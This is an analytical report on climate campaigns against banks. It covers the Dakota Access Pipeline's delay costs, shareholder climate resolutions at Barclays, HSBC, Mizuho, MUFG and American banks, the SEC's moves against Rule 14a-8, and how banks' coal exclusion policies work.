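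A refusal to lend could have hurt the project before August 2016, when the owners were still looking for lenders, or in August 2019, when they had to repay or refinance the loan. By 2019, however, the owners could show new lenders two years of income from the pipeline.

### What the delay cost, and who caused it

The pipeline opened five months late. In *Dakota Access Pipeline controversy cost companies at least $7.5 billion, study finds* (2018), CU Boulder, the researchers' university, announced that the companies had lost at least that sum. But about half of it is what the owners had always planned to spend. Fredericks and colleagues add up the total as follows:

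| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cost of the project | $3.78 billion | $3.78 billion |
| Extra operating costs from delay | $1.85 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Costs of the protests | $0.30 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Fall in Energy Transfer Partners' market value | $1.60 billion | $1.60 billion |
| Total | about $7.5 billion | about $7.9 billion |

Without the planned cost, the loss comes to between $3.75 billion and $4.15 billion, but that estimate is still too high. The fall in market value should already reflect what investors expected the delay to cost, so adding it to the cost of the delay counts some of the loss twice. The other figures come from the company's claims in court, where it was arguing against an injunction or suing for damages, so it had reason to make them large.

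The high estimate also relies on a claim that the company would lose $900 million for every month of delay. That figure looks like a mistake, because the same filing lists lost revenue of $913 million for all of 2017. Enbridge, which was buying into the pipeline, told the court it expected to lose $600,000 a day on a 27.6% interest in the revenue. That implies about $2.2 million a day for all the owners, or roughly $330 million over five months. Using $330 million instead of the full year's revenue lowers the low estimate of extra operating costs from $1.85 billion to about $1.27 billion.

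Fredericks and colleagues used an event study to link the protests to the share price. They estimated how the shares would normally move with the stock market, and treated the difference on a given day as the effect of that day's events. The shares did 4.6 percentage points worse than expected on September 9, 2016, when three federal agencies asked the company to stop work near the lake, but 7.5 points better on November 14, when the Corps delayed its decision on the easement. One of the largest falls, 7.7 points, came on November 21, after police had turned water cannon on protesters. But Energy Transfer Partners announced a merger that same day, and investors expected it to cut their payouts by about a quarter. None of the seven events in the main test was a city's vote or a bank's withdrawal, so the study cannot show whether the bank campaign moved the price.

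The delay is fairly well documented. The government held up the easement while the tribe was in court and thousands of people were at the camp. The lawsuits and the camps probably worked together, since the camps drew the national attention that made the permit a political matter, and the suits gave officials legal questions to review. The lawsuits also had an effect of their own. When a federal court ordered the pipeline to shut down in July 2020, Energy Transfer lost nearly $2.5 billion in market value in a day, according to First Peoples Worldwide (2020), the group behind the Colorado study. The Corps later allowed the pipeline to keep running during a new environmental review.

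The best evidence that the bank campaign also hurt the company financially is its own lawsuit. In 2017 it sued Greenpeace, BankTrack and others for at least $300 million, listing "impaired access to the capital markets and increased cost of capital" among the harms. The company had an obvious interest in claiming these harms, and a federal judge dismissed the claims against BankTrack in 2018. Fredericks and colleagues took their figure for the costs of the protests from this suit.

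### Rules on indigenous consent

Thirteen of the 17 banks had signed the Equator Principles, voluntary standards for managing the social and environmental risks of projects. Critics said the loan broke the banks' commitment to free, prior and informed consent, which lets indigenous peoples accept or refuse a project before it starts, knowing its likely effects. ING replied that it had checked the government permits and obtained approval from an independent legal review and an independent consultant.

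In November 2017 the banks' association announced that it would revise these rules with particular attention to indigenous rights, and it adopted the new version two years later. For projects in rich countries such as the United States, where banks had largely relied on national law, an independent consultant must now evaluate how the borrower consulted indigenous peoples, but the bank still decides whether to lend. Shareholders have since also pressed banks on indigenous rights at annual meetings.

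The Principles apply mainly to project finance and to loans for an identified project. They do not cover a pipeline company's general credit line, which can be much larger than a project loan. Food & Water Watch put Wells Fargo's project loans and revolving credit behind the pipeline at $467 million, nearly four times the bank's share of the project loan.

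## Climate resolutions at the annual meetings of banks

Depositors who object to a bank's coal loans can do little except leave, but shareholders can file a resolution, a proposal that all the owners vote on at the bank's annual meeting. Since 2020 climate groups have filed resolutions at many of the largest British, Japanese and American banks. The main ones all failed where the board opposed them, though one at JPMorgan Chase came within half a percentage point of a majority. Several banks still made promises between the filing and the meeting, and some of these promises went further than any made after a vote.

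### Who can file, and what counts as winning

Filing a resolution is fairly easy in all three countries. In Britain, 100 shareholders can file together if they hold an average of £100 of paid-up share capital each. Barclays shares have a face value of 25 pence, so that means an average of about 400 shares each, which cost around £700 in January 2020. Japan requires 300 voting units, which at Mizuho in 2020 meant 30,000 shares worth roughly $40,000. In the United States, one person with $2,000 of shares can file after holding them for three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed that holding period (SEC 2019) and adopted it in 2020.

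Winning is harder, and it means different things:

| | Britain | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | 5% of votes, or 100 shareholders with £100 of paid-up capital each on average | 1% of votes or 300 voting units, for six months | $2,000 of shares for three years, or more for a shorter time |
| Votes needed | 75% | Two-thirds | Usually more than half |
| Effect of passing | Binds the board | Amends the company's articles | Advice to the board |
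| Lower thresholds | 20%: the board should respond publicly | None | 5%, 15% and 25%: the right to file again |

A climate resolution that won 24% of the vote would fall 51 points short of passing at a British bank and 43 points short at a Japanese one. The UK Corporate Governance Code would still expect the British bank to explain how it will consult shareholders and to report back within six months, because it applies when 20% or more of votes go against a board's advice, as KPMG's *Review of the 2020 AGM season* (2021) describes. The result would not oblige the Japanese bank to do anything.

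The American result is 26 points short of a majority, and the bank could ignore even a majority vote. The result matters mainly because it usually lets the filer submit the proposal again. A proposal needs 5% on its first vote, 15% on its second and 25% on its third, or the company can refuse similar proposals for three years. The SEC chose these levels after finding that 98% of the repeat proposals that eventually won a majority had started above 5%.

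A resolution that binds the board is more useful to campaigners if it passes. In April 2026 the oil company BP asked its shareholders to revoke two climate resolutions from 2015 and 2019. It needed 75% of the vote and got less than half, according to Taylor, Kehoe and Bolger (2026), in *Minerva Proxy Update*. But some investors who share the campaigners' aim will not vote to bind the board, so more shareholders may be unhappy with a British or Japanese bank than its vote count shows.

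### Barclays and HSBC

In January 2020 ShareAction, with several institutional investors and a group of individual shareholders, filed a resolution asking Barclays to phase out financing for energy companies and utilities that were not aligned with the Paris Agreement. As more investors promised support, the board responded in March with its own resolution to become a net-zero bank by 2050, according to BloombergQuint's *Barclays Shareholders Vote to Support U.K. Bank's Climate Plan*. ShareAction advised shareholders to vote for both. Barclays (2020) opposed ShareAction's resolution in its notice of the meeting, chiefly because a special resolution would bind the bank to everything in it.

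Barclays (2020) reported in May that 99.93% of votes cast supported the board's resolution and 23.95% supported ShareAction's. Investors withheld the votes of another 1.56 billion shares on ShareAction's resolution and about 10 million on the board's. Withheld votes do not count in law. BankTrack's *24% of shareholders voice dissent at Barclays’ current fossil fuel support* gives ShareAction's calculation that, with withheld votes included, almost 34% of the shares voted did not follow the board. Many of the investors who withheld their votes probably wanted to show discontent without binding the bank.

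Barclays set its first targets for the emissions of its energy and power clients that November. Portfolio Adviser's *Mixed reaction as just 14% vote in favour of Barclays’ climate resolution* reported a complaint from Market Forces that the bank had still put $27 billion into fossil fuels in 2020 and had increased its funding for fracking, tar sands and Arctic oil by 32%. The 2020 figure is weak evidence of the vote's effect, because a third of the year had passed before the meeting and companies borrowed heavily when the pandemic began. But it does show that a promise for 2050 did not quickly change what the bank financed.

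Market Forces filed its own resolution in 2021, asking for better targets to phase out financial services to fossil fuel projects. It won 14.04% of the vote, according to *Market Forces climate change resolution*, a record kept by PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. A year later the board put its climate strategy to a vote. Dissent fell less than one percentage point short of 20%, but ShareAction still asked the bank to respond formally.

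In January 2021 ShareAction and investors including the fund managers Amundi and Man Group filed a resolution asking HSBC for targets to reduce its exposure to fossil fuels, starting with coal. In March the board proposed its own resolution, which committed HSBC to end financing of coal power and thermal coal mining by 2030 in the European Union and other rich countries, and by 2040 elsewhere. ShareAction withdrew its resolution, and the board's passed in May with 99.7% of the vote. HSBC published a coal policy that December, and a year later it said it would stop providing finance specifically for new oil and gas fields.

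### Mizuho and MUFG

Kiko Network, a Japanese environmental group, filed the country's first climate resolution in 2020, at the bank Mizuho. It asked the bank to disclose a plan for aligning its investments with the Paris Agreement. The two largest proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, which tell investors how to vote, backed it, according to Kiko Network's *Massive global shareholder backing for Mizuho climate shareholder proposal* (2020). The resolution won 34.52% of the vote, about half of what it needed.

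According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2020), the board had replied that Mizuho already published such information and had similar provisions in its environmental policy. Kiko Network later looked at how institutions had voted and found that some of the 15 that opposed the resolution supported its aim but objected to amending the articles of incorporation, although Japanese filers commonly use that route.

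In the months around the vote, Mizuho said it would stop lending for new coal power plants. In 2021 it moved the date for ending its existing loans to coal plants from 2050 to 2040. These were real changes to its coal business, but its total fossil fuel financing stayed high and still ranked fourth in the world in 2025.

The next target was MUFG, Japan's largest bank. Kiko Network and three shareholders connected to Market Forces, Rainforest Action Network and 350.org filed a resolution in 2021 asking it for a similar plan. About a month before the meeting, MUFG pledged to bring the emissions from its financing to net zero by 2050. The resolution then won about 23% of the vote. In 2022, MUFG published 2030 targets for its clients in power and in oil and gas.

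Support in Japan has since fallen. In 2024 a resolution asking Mizuho how it assessed its clients' climate plans got 22.58% of the vote, according to PRI's *Partial amendment to the Articles of Incorporation*. A later resolution on the same subject got 10.00%, according to PRI's *Disclosure of assessment of clients’ climate change transition plans*.

### American banks

In May 2020, 49.6% of votes at JPMorgan Chase backed a resolution from As You Sow, a Californian shareholder group, asking the bank to report on whether and how it would align its lending with the Paris Agreement. It was the first resolution in the American series and received the highest vote. The bank committed that October to align its lending and published 2030 targets in May 2021. The targets were for emissions per unit of energy, so total emissions could still rise if its clients produced more.

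Filers increased their demands from 2022, when members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of mostly religious investors, asked banks to stop financing new fossil fuel supply.

| Year | Demand | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Report on aligning lending with the Paris Agreement | JPMorgan Chase 49.6% |
| 2022 | End finance for new fossil fuel supply | Citi 12.8%, Wells Fargo 11%, Bank of America 11%, JPMorgan Chase 10.9% |
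| 2023 | End finance for new fossil fuel supply | Citi 10%, JPMorgan Chase 8%, Bank of America 7% |
| 2023 | Set targets for total emissions | JPMorgan Chase 12%, Bank of America 11.5% |
| 2023 | Publish a plan for meeting 2030 targets | JPMorgan Chase 35%, Wells Fargo 30.8%, Bank of America 28.5% |
| 2024 | Disclose the ratio of clean to fossil energy financing | Goldman Sachs 29%, Bank of America 26%, Morgan Stanley 23% |

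In 2023, JPMorgan Chase shareholders were more than four times as likely to support a published plan as an end to finance for new fossil fuel supply. The 2022 figures come from Utility Dive and Sierra Club (2022), the 2023 figures from Common Dreams, Sierra Club (2023) and Sierra Club's *JPMorgan Chase Shareholders Vote on Climate Proposals at Annual Meeting* (2023), and the preliminary 2024 figures from two Sierra Club sources (2024).

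The banks argued in 2022 that they were already helping energy clients to change. American Banker's *Big bank shareholders vote down climate change proposals* reports that Wells Fargo's board wrote that the proposal was not "reasonable based on current energy usage", and that some executives pointed to soaring gas prices. Most investors sided with the banks, which did not adopt the proposed ban. Four years later, JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Morgan Stanley still had no rule against project finance for new oil and gas fields (ShareAction, 2026).

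All three of the 2023 votes on new supply in the table were second attempts that fell below the 15% needed to refile, so these banks could refuse similar proposals for three years. This may be one reason why the main climate proposal of 2024 asked for a number.

### Proposals that filers withdraw

In 2024 the New York City Comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, filed shareholder proposals asking several banks to disclose an energy financing ratio. JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Royal Bank of Canada agreed, and the comptroller withdrew the proposals there. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley let the proposals go to a vote, and shareholders voted them down, which left those banks free not to disclose the ratio. By April 2026 JPMorgan Chase and Citi had published their ratios, according to Stand.earth's *Wells Fargo Dodges Accountability on Legal Risks, Energy and Indigenous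 Rights* (2026).

Before the meeting, the board does not know how the vote on a climate resolution will go. The shareholder who filed it can therefore bargain by offering to withdraw it and spare the board an embarrassing result. The filer loses this bargaining power once the vote is held and the board knows how many shareholders it would disappoint by ignoring the resolution. The SEC now complains that its own rules give filers this power, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

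Average support is a poor measure of what resolutions achieve, because banks settle some proposals to avoid a vote, and those drop out of the average. Some never enter the statistics. *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (Briggs, Ising and colleagues, 2026), for example, leaves out proposals that filers withdrew without public disclosure.

The comparison makes withdrawals look somewhat more effective than they are, because the banks that agree to a request are probably those that mind it least. A board can also reverse its promise. HSBC weakened its 2030 targets in 2025, and in October of that year JPMorgan Chase dropped its outright exclusions for coal mines, coal plants and Arctic oil. A filer's bargaining power also depends on how much support its resolution could expect in a vote, so a bank that expects 10% has little reason to offer anything.

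### Why asset managers vote no

Few proposals can pass at the big American banks without the votes of BlackRock and Vanguard, the banks' largest shareholders. Much of their money is in index funds, which must hold every company in an index, so those funds cannot sell a bank over its policies. BlackRock voted against the Mizuho resolution in 2020. Its support for environmental and social proposals worldwide then fell from 47% in the year to June 2021 to about 4% in the year to June 2024.

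Asset managers have a reasonable case for voting against climate resolutions. They manage other people's savings, and most of those people did not hire them to make climate policy. A bank's executives know more than its shareholders about its borrowers. A financing ban may also cost the bank money without reducing emissions. Suppose a bank earns $200 million a year from companies opening new oil fields. If it withdraws and rivals take over all the business, its shareholders lose the $200 million and the companies drill the same wells.

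The income a bank loses by refusing to finance fossil fuels matters less to an index fund than to other investors, because the fund also owns shares in rival banks. It also owns shares in insurers, farms and property companies that climate change will damage, which gives it a financial reason to want lower emissions. But these points support the campaigners' case only if the borrowers cannot get the money elsewhere.

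BlackRock said in 2022 that it was opposing more proposals because they had become too prescriptive. That fits the 2023 votes, in which investors backed plans and rejected bans, but it explains the later fall in support less well. A 2026 proposal that JPMorgan Chase report on whether its lobbying matched its public positions won only 13.2%, compared with 31.6% for a similar one in 2023, even though it would not have restricted the bank's business. At the same 2026 meeting, a proposal to split the jobs of chair and chief executive won 35.1%, little changed from 36.6% in 2025, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan shareholders reject call for more lobbying disclosures* (2026). Many investors were therefore still willing to oppose the board, but they had probably turned away from social and climate causes, at a time when Republican officials were attacking asset managers for supporting those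 causes and several states had sued.

### The SEC's retreat and the 2026 season

In the United States, SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a company to print an eligible shareholder proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders with the ballot, unless one of 13 exceptions applies. A company that wanted to leave a proposal out used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. In early 2025 the staff refused several banks' requests to leave out climate proposals, according to ESG Dive, even though new guidance that February had generally made it easier to exclude proposals.

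On November 17, 2025, the SEC announced that its staff would stop judging nearly all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. A company could now exclude a proposal on its own reading of the rule, as long as it gave notice. A filer who disagreed had to go to court. Filers brought six lawsuits during the 2026 season, and none of the best-known ones was against a bank. In one, New York pension funds sued AT&T, which quickly agreed to put their proposal to a vote, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026).

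Shareholders submitted 627 proposals on all subjects in 2026, 19% fewer than in 2025. Environmental proposals fell from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman suggests that filers moved to subjects that companies could not easily exclude. No environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Support averaged 1.7% for proposals against environmental and social causes and 13.3% for those in favour, one of which, on climate, reached 47%, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG and Anti-ESG Shareholder Proposals in 2026* (2026).

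Randall (2026) reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds rose to 27.9%. The rise probably reflects the larger share of governance proposals, which investors like, and is not a sign of a recovery in climate votes.

Citi faced no shareholder proposals for the first time in years, after four in 2025, according to American Banker's *More Citi shareholders vote 'no' on say-on-pay* (2026). Wells Fargo's shareholders rejected three proposals, on the energy financing ratio, the risk of climate lawsuits and Indigenous rights.

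On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues that the law never gave it the power to decide what shareholders may put on a company's ballot, that this is a matter for the states, and that the rule has become costly and serves the interests of a few. Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting, but would generally have to prepare its own documents and send them to other shareholders at its own expense. When a shareholder returns the company's ballot, the SEC also wants to let the company cast that shareholder's votes on proposals the ballot omits, unless the shareholder ticks a box to forbid it.

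The SEC's commissioners are all Republican appointees, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), expects them to approve the plan to rescind the rule, though a court challenge is likely. They had not done so by December 1, 2026, when McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026) urged Congress to oppose the plan. The rule should still be in force for the 2027 meetings, with companies again deciding for themselves which resolutions to exclude.

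### Votes against directors

Campaigners increasingly ask investors to vote against a bank's directors, because the bank can exclude a climate resolution but must still elect directors at its annual meeting. The oil company BP kept a climate resolution off its ballot in 2026, and around 18% of votes then went against its chair.

The same tactic has hurt banks less. ShareAction urged shareholders of JPMorgan Chase to vote against Jamie Dimon, the chair and chief executive, because the bank had dropped its coal and Arctic exclusions. In May 2026 every director received at least 92.37% of the votes, so opposition to Dimon was below 8% (company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, 2026). In 2023, before the bank had dropped any exclusions, 9% opposed the directors responsible for overseeing climate risk.

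Nearly 8% of votes went against HSBC's new chair, Brendan Nelson, in 2026 after ShareAction campaigned against him over the bank's weaker targets. Less than 2% had gone against his predecessor a year earlier, so the campaign probably had some effect. Nelson agreed at the meeting to see ShareAction and investors, according to LBC's *HSBC sees shareholder pushback against chair at AGM amid climate action concerns*. But the vote against him was far below the 20% at which companies are expected to respond under the UK Corporate Governance Code.

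Large American asset managers have another reason to avoid this tactic. Guidance that the SEC revised in 2025 may require an investor with more than 5% of a company to disclose much more if it ties its vote on directors to a demand. BlackRock and Vanguard both hold more than 5% of JPMorgan Chase.

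## What the coal exclusion policies adopted after 2015 say

By April 2023, 202 large banks, insurers, investors and public lenders had published exclusion policies on coal. Some of these policies exclude any company that mines or burns a lot of coal, while others exclude only the financing of new coal plants and still allow loans to the companies that build them. In 2020 most banks with a policy ruled out project finance for a new coal plant, but fewer than one in five ruled out a general loan to an existing client that earned 20% of its revenue from coal.

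### From three institutions to 202

Government-owned lenders were the first to restrict coal finance. In June 2013 President Obama called for an end to American public finance for new coal plants abroad, except in the poorest countries. In July the World Bank, whose largest shareholder is the United States, stopped financing new coal plants and mines except in "rare circumstances". The European Investment Bank restricted its coal lending the same month, and Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, also began to exclude coal companies that year. This early history comes from *Over 100 Global Financial Institutions Are Exiting Coal, With More to Come* (Buckley, 2019), a survey for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group that favours a move away from coal.

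The first large commercial banks followed in May 2015, seven months before the Paris climate conference. Bank of America said it would reduce its lending to coal miners, and Crédit Agricole stopped financing coal mining projects. The French insurer AXA began selling coal investments that month. By the end of the year, Natixis, Citi, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, the German insurer Allianz and Norway's sovereign wealth fund had adopted restrictions. In November, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, barred 35 export credit agencies from supporting the less efficient kinds of coal plant.

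IEEFA's *200 and Counting* repeated the survey in 2023:

| Institutions with a coal policy | February 2019 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | 34 | 87 |
| Insurers and reinsurers | 20 | 51 |
| Asset managers and owners | Not counted | 36 |
| Export credit agencies | 35 | 17 |
| Development banks and similar lenders | 16 | 10 |
| Central banks | Not counted | 1 |
| Total | 105 | 202 |

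IEEFA describes this as a doubling, but the two totals cover different sets of institutions. A third of the 2019 total were export credit agencies that had all come under one OECD agreement. The 2023 total includes asset managers and pension funds, which Buckley left out, and only the export credit agencies that IEEFA considered large enough. The number of banks and insurers, a cleaner comparison, rose from 54 to 138. IEEFA found 35 new policies in 2020 and 31 in 2021, but only five in 2022, although 46 institutions tightened an existing policy that year.

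In 2021 the three governments that had provided most of the public financing for coal plants abroad also changed their policies. South Korea announced in April that it would stop financing new ones. In June Japan joined the other G7 countries in promising to end direct government support by the end of the year, except for plants that capture their carbon. In September President Xi Jinping told the United Nations that China would build no new coal power projects abroad. His promise did not cover plants inside China. Choi reported in the South China Morning Post that only three Chinese financial institutions had a formal coal policy by 2023.

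### Projects and companies

Green and Vallee collected the coal policies of 82 banks and rewrote each one as a set of logical conditions, such as whether the money pays for a new plant or whether the borrower is already a client. They then worked out which of 14 hypothetical deals each bank would refuse. These are the results for six of the deals, in 2020 and at the date when each policy becomes strictest:

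| Deal | Banks refusing in 2020 | Banks refusing at the strictest date |
|---|---|---|
| Project finance, new coal plant, existing client | 69% | 93% |
| Project finance, expansion of a coal plant, existing client | 46% | 69% |
| Project finance, new coal mine, new client | 50% | 73% |
| Project finance, new coal mine, existing client | 30% | 43% |
| General finance, power company with at least 20% of revenue from coal, existing client | 19% | 34% |
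| General finance, mining company with at least 20% of revenue from coal, existing client | 15% | 30% |

A rule against project finance leaves a large gap, because coal companies can usually pay for a mine in other ways. Urgewald's *Still Burning* (2025) traced bank funding to companies developing new metallurgical coal mines and found that only 2.9% of it was project finance. Owners also now pay for more coal projects themselves. According to Moore's *New data insights*, their equity made up nearly three-quarters of the coal financing completed in the first half of 2026, compared with a historical average of around 14%.

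A bank that wants to exclude companies as well as projects has to define a coal company. The most common test is coal's share of revenue, which appears in 42% of the policies that Green and Vallee coded. This test catches a small company that mines only coal, but misses a giant that mines far more coal and earns most of its money from copper. A limit in tonnes of coal or gigawatts of generating capacity does the reverse. Crédit Mutuel, the French bank whose policy IEEFA considers the most comprehensive, uses both tests. It excludes companies that get more than 20% of their revenue or electricity from coal, mine more than 10 million tonnes a year or own more than 5 gigawatts of coal plants.

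Some policies also exclude companies of any size because of their expansion plans. AXA, which applies its rules to both its investments and its insurance, started in 2017 by excluding companies that planned more than 3 gigawatts of new coal plants. By 2019 it had cut the limit to 300 megawatts, low enough to exclude a company planning a single large plant.

### Exceptions for clients, countries and technologies

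In its coal policy, Wells Fargo wrote that it would "limit and reduce our credit exposure" to coal mining, a phrase that sets no date or amount. It would also keep serving existing coal clients with "capital markets expertise", which would include helping them sell bonds. The bank could therefore shrink its coal loans and still raise money for the same companies. Green and Vallee counted only its ban on mountaintop removal as a real restriction.

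Goldman Sachs said in 2015 that it was reducing its lending to coal miners. Buckley left the bank out of his count because those loans were already small and its total coal financing, which includes securities underwriting, reportedly grew by half between 2015 and 2018. Most policies, however, treat bonds and loans alike, according to Green and Vallee.

HSBC ended finance for new coal plants in 2018 but made an exception until the end of 2023 for Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam, three of the five countries with the most planned coal capacity. Citi's 2018 rule allowed project finance for the most efficient type of plant in countries where less than 90% of people had electricity, if the plant fitted the country's climate plan. One argument for such exceptions is that people without electricity have more to lose from a ban. But most new coal plants were planned in poorer countries, so the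 exceptions could cover much of the business the rules were supposed to end. Counts of coal policies also depend on judgement. Buckley, for example, counted Citi as a bank with a coal policy but left out JPMorgan Chase, whose rule also covered only project finance for less efficient plants.

Banks and campaigners also disagree about what a rule means. UBS says it will not finance "coal-mining companies engaged in MTR operations" (mountaintop removal), and Deutsche Bank adopted its own exclusion in 2016. Urgewald accuses both of breaking their rules by financing Glencore, which uses the method in Canada. It attributes $7 million to UBS and $5 million to Deutsche Bank, counting only the part of each deal that it assigns to metallurgical coal. UBS could answer that Glencore is not a coal-mining company, since it also mines metals and trades commodities. Wells Fargo avoids this problem by refusing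 only coal producers "engaged primarily in MTR mining".

A phase-out date commits a bank to end its remaining coal business, usually by 2030 in rich countries and 2040 elsewhere. Of the 99 largest banks, 24 had a plan to end coal finance by 2040, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks pour $385B into coal since COP26*. The date may apply only to companies above a threshold. The American insurer AIG promised to drop by 2030 companies that get 30% or more of their revenue from coal, and can keep the rest indefinitely.

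### The exemption for metallurgical coal

Most coal policies do not cover metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. Of 318 large institutions that Reclaim Finance assessed, 146 had a coal policy and only 14 of those policies covered metallurgical coal, mostly at the project level. BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole were the first banks to stop financing new metallurgical coal mines. Between 2022 and 2024, they still provided $186 million and $153 million, respectively, to companies expanding such mines, which placed both among the top five European banks on Urgewald's list.

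Banks defend the exemption for metallurgical coal by arguing that the energy transition needs steel, for wind turbines among other things, and most steel still comes from furnaces that use coal. Urgewald replies that metallurgical coal does the same climate damage as thermal coal and that the two often come from the same mine. When prices shift, metallurgical coal may also be burned in power stations. A bank that finances a metallurgical mine may therefore also be financing thermal coal.

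The exemption also lets a thermal coal company borrow. In 2024 Deutsche Bank, Jefferies and the investment firm KKR provided a $2 billion loan to Peabody Energy, a large American coal miner, which wanted to buy five mines in order to produce more metallurgical coal. Deutsche Bank had ended project finance for new thermal coal mines in 2017, but this was a loan to a company for existing mines. (Peabody later abandoned the purchase because of a mine fire.)

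### One mining group under three policies

A hypothetical mining group has revenue of $10 billion a year. It sells 15 million tonnes of thermal coal at $160 a tonne, which brings in $2.4 billion, or 24% of its revenue. The rest comes from copper and iron ore. It does not use mountaintop removal, and it plans to open one new thermal coal mine and one new metallurgical coal mine.

The group approaches three banks. Under the policy that MUFG had in 2020, the bank refuses new coal power plants and mountaintop removal projects. Barclays' policy bars project finance for new thermal coal mines and plants. It also excludes companies that earn more than 50% of their revenue from thermal coal from 2020, more than 30% from 2025 and more than 10% from 2030. Crédit Mutuel applies the limits described above. The policies would permit the following:

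| Request | MUFG | Barclays | Crédit Mutuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project loan for the thermal coal mine, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Project loan for the metallurgical coal mine, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| General loan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| General loan, 2030 | Yes | No | No |

Under its policy, Barclays would refuse a loan for a thermal coal mine in 2025, but the mine's owner could take a general loan from Barclays that year and spend it on the mine. Green and Vallee measure a policy's strength as the fraction of their hypothetical deals that the bank would refuse. When each policy is at its strictest, MUFG scores 0.14 and Barclays 0.93. More than half of Barclays' score comes from its ban on project finance for coal, which has applied since 2019. The rest comes from its limits on financing coal companies, which become strictest only in 2030.

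The price of coal can also change whether a bank may lend to the group. If it doubled to $320 a tonne, coal would bring in 39% of the group's revenue, and Barclays would have to refuse the general loan in 2025. If it fell to $100, the share would drop to 16%, below Crédit Mutuel's revenue limit. Crédit Mutuel would still exclude the group, because it would still mine 15 million tonnes, which is above the bank's production limit. The group could also reduce coal's share of its revenue by buying a copper company, without closing a mine.

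### The Global Coal Exit List and the Coal Policy Tool

To apply a threshold, a bank needs to know how much coal each client mines, burns and plans to add. Urgewald's Global Coal Exit List supplies these figures. In 2021 a company went on the list if it met any one of three conditions:

- It got at least 20% of its revenue or power from coal.
- It mined at least 10 million tonnes of thermal coal a year or had at least 5 gigawatts of coal plants.
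- It was developing new coal mines, plants or infrastructure.

The invented mining group meets all three. According to Urgewald (2025), the list covered 935 parent companies in 2021 and more than 1,500 in 2025, when 669 financial institutions in 31 countries were using it. A bank that uses the list does not have to exclude every company on it, and can instead apply a looser threshold to Urgewald's figures.

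The number of companies a policy excludes depends heavily on the condition it sets. Of the 1,433 companies listed in Urgewald's *The 2023 Global Coal Exit List* (2023), 577 were still developing new coal assets and only 71 had announced a date for leaving coal. A bank that excluded every developer would rule out 40% of the listed companies, and one that demanded an exit date would rule out 95%. Urgewald has since published a separate list of companies that develop metallurgical coal mines, and in 2026 the Finnish pension fund Ilmarinen decided to sell its holdings in all such companies.

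Urgewald lists coal companies, and Reclaim Finance grades the banks, insurers and investors that serve them. Reclaim Finance launched its Coal Policy Tool in September 2020 with scores for 214 institutions on five criteria: how their policies treat new projects, companies planning expansion, companies that depend on coal, the largest producers and the final phase-out. The thresholds that Reclaim Finance and Urgewald (2021) ask banks to adopt are nearly the same as the conditions for the Global Coal Exit List, so a bank that excluded every listed company would score well on most of the criteria.

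Only 16 of the 214 institutions had a robust phase-out policy, according to the launch announcement reproduced in Better Society's *Major loopholes in coal policies*. GTR's *French financial institutions have most robust coal policies in place* reported that French institutions did best and that most others still allowed direct support for new coal projects. IEEFA would count many of the weaker policies in its total, which is why one research group can find rapid progress where another finds very little.

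The tool is now called the Coal Policy Tracker. By February 2024 it covered 505 institutions and had added two criteria, for metallurgical coal projects and the companies expanding them. Reclaim Finance's *Analysing the quality of coal policies* explains that the tracker has special marks for institutions that are preparing a new policy and for those Reclaim Finance has asked to clarify an unclear one. Banks therefore have some chance to respond to their scores, but Reclaim Finance decides what counts as a good policy. A bank that thinks gradual pressure on a coal client works better than exclusion will score badly however well it applies that approach.

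### Why banks adopted the policies

Banks have attributed their coal policies to financial risk, public concern and government climate goals. Wells Fargo gave the most detailed financial explanation, noting that coal's share of American electricity had fallen from 50% in 2005 to 30% in 2017, and that an index of large coal companies' shares had lost more than 90% of its value between 2011 and 2017. The early American policies fit the financial explanation fairly well. Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase began by restricting loans to miners, whose industry was collapsing in the United States, and Citi did not restrict coal plants until late 2018.

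But Green and Vallee found that a bank's coal lending did not predict how strict its policy was. This is evidence against credit risk as the reason some banks adopted stricter policies than others. Credit risk could still have motivated all the banks, since a comparison between banks cannot detect a cause that affected them all equally.

In 2021 and 2022, coal miners made record profits, yet financial institutions tightened existing coal policies 110 times. IEEFA takes the tightening as a sign that financial firms doubted coal's long-term prospects, but the net-zero pledges of the time explain it at least as well. By early 2023, 48 of the 87 banks on IEEFA's list had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group founded in 2021 whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Several of these banks tightened their coal policies after joining.

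The evidence on reputation is mostly indirect. Wells Fargo mentioned "elevated community concerns" about mountaintop removal, and Urgewald claims that its pressure led Deutsche Bank to exclude the practice. Large banks also tend to adopt coal policies, which fits a concern for reputation. In Green and Vallee's analysis, size alone accounted for about 27% of the differences between banks. Banks with high environmental ratings also had stricter policies, but the ratings date from 2020, when many of the policies already existed, so the policies may have raised the ratings.

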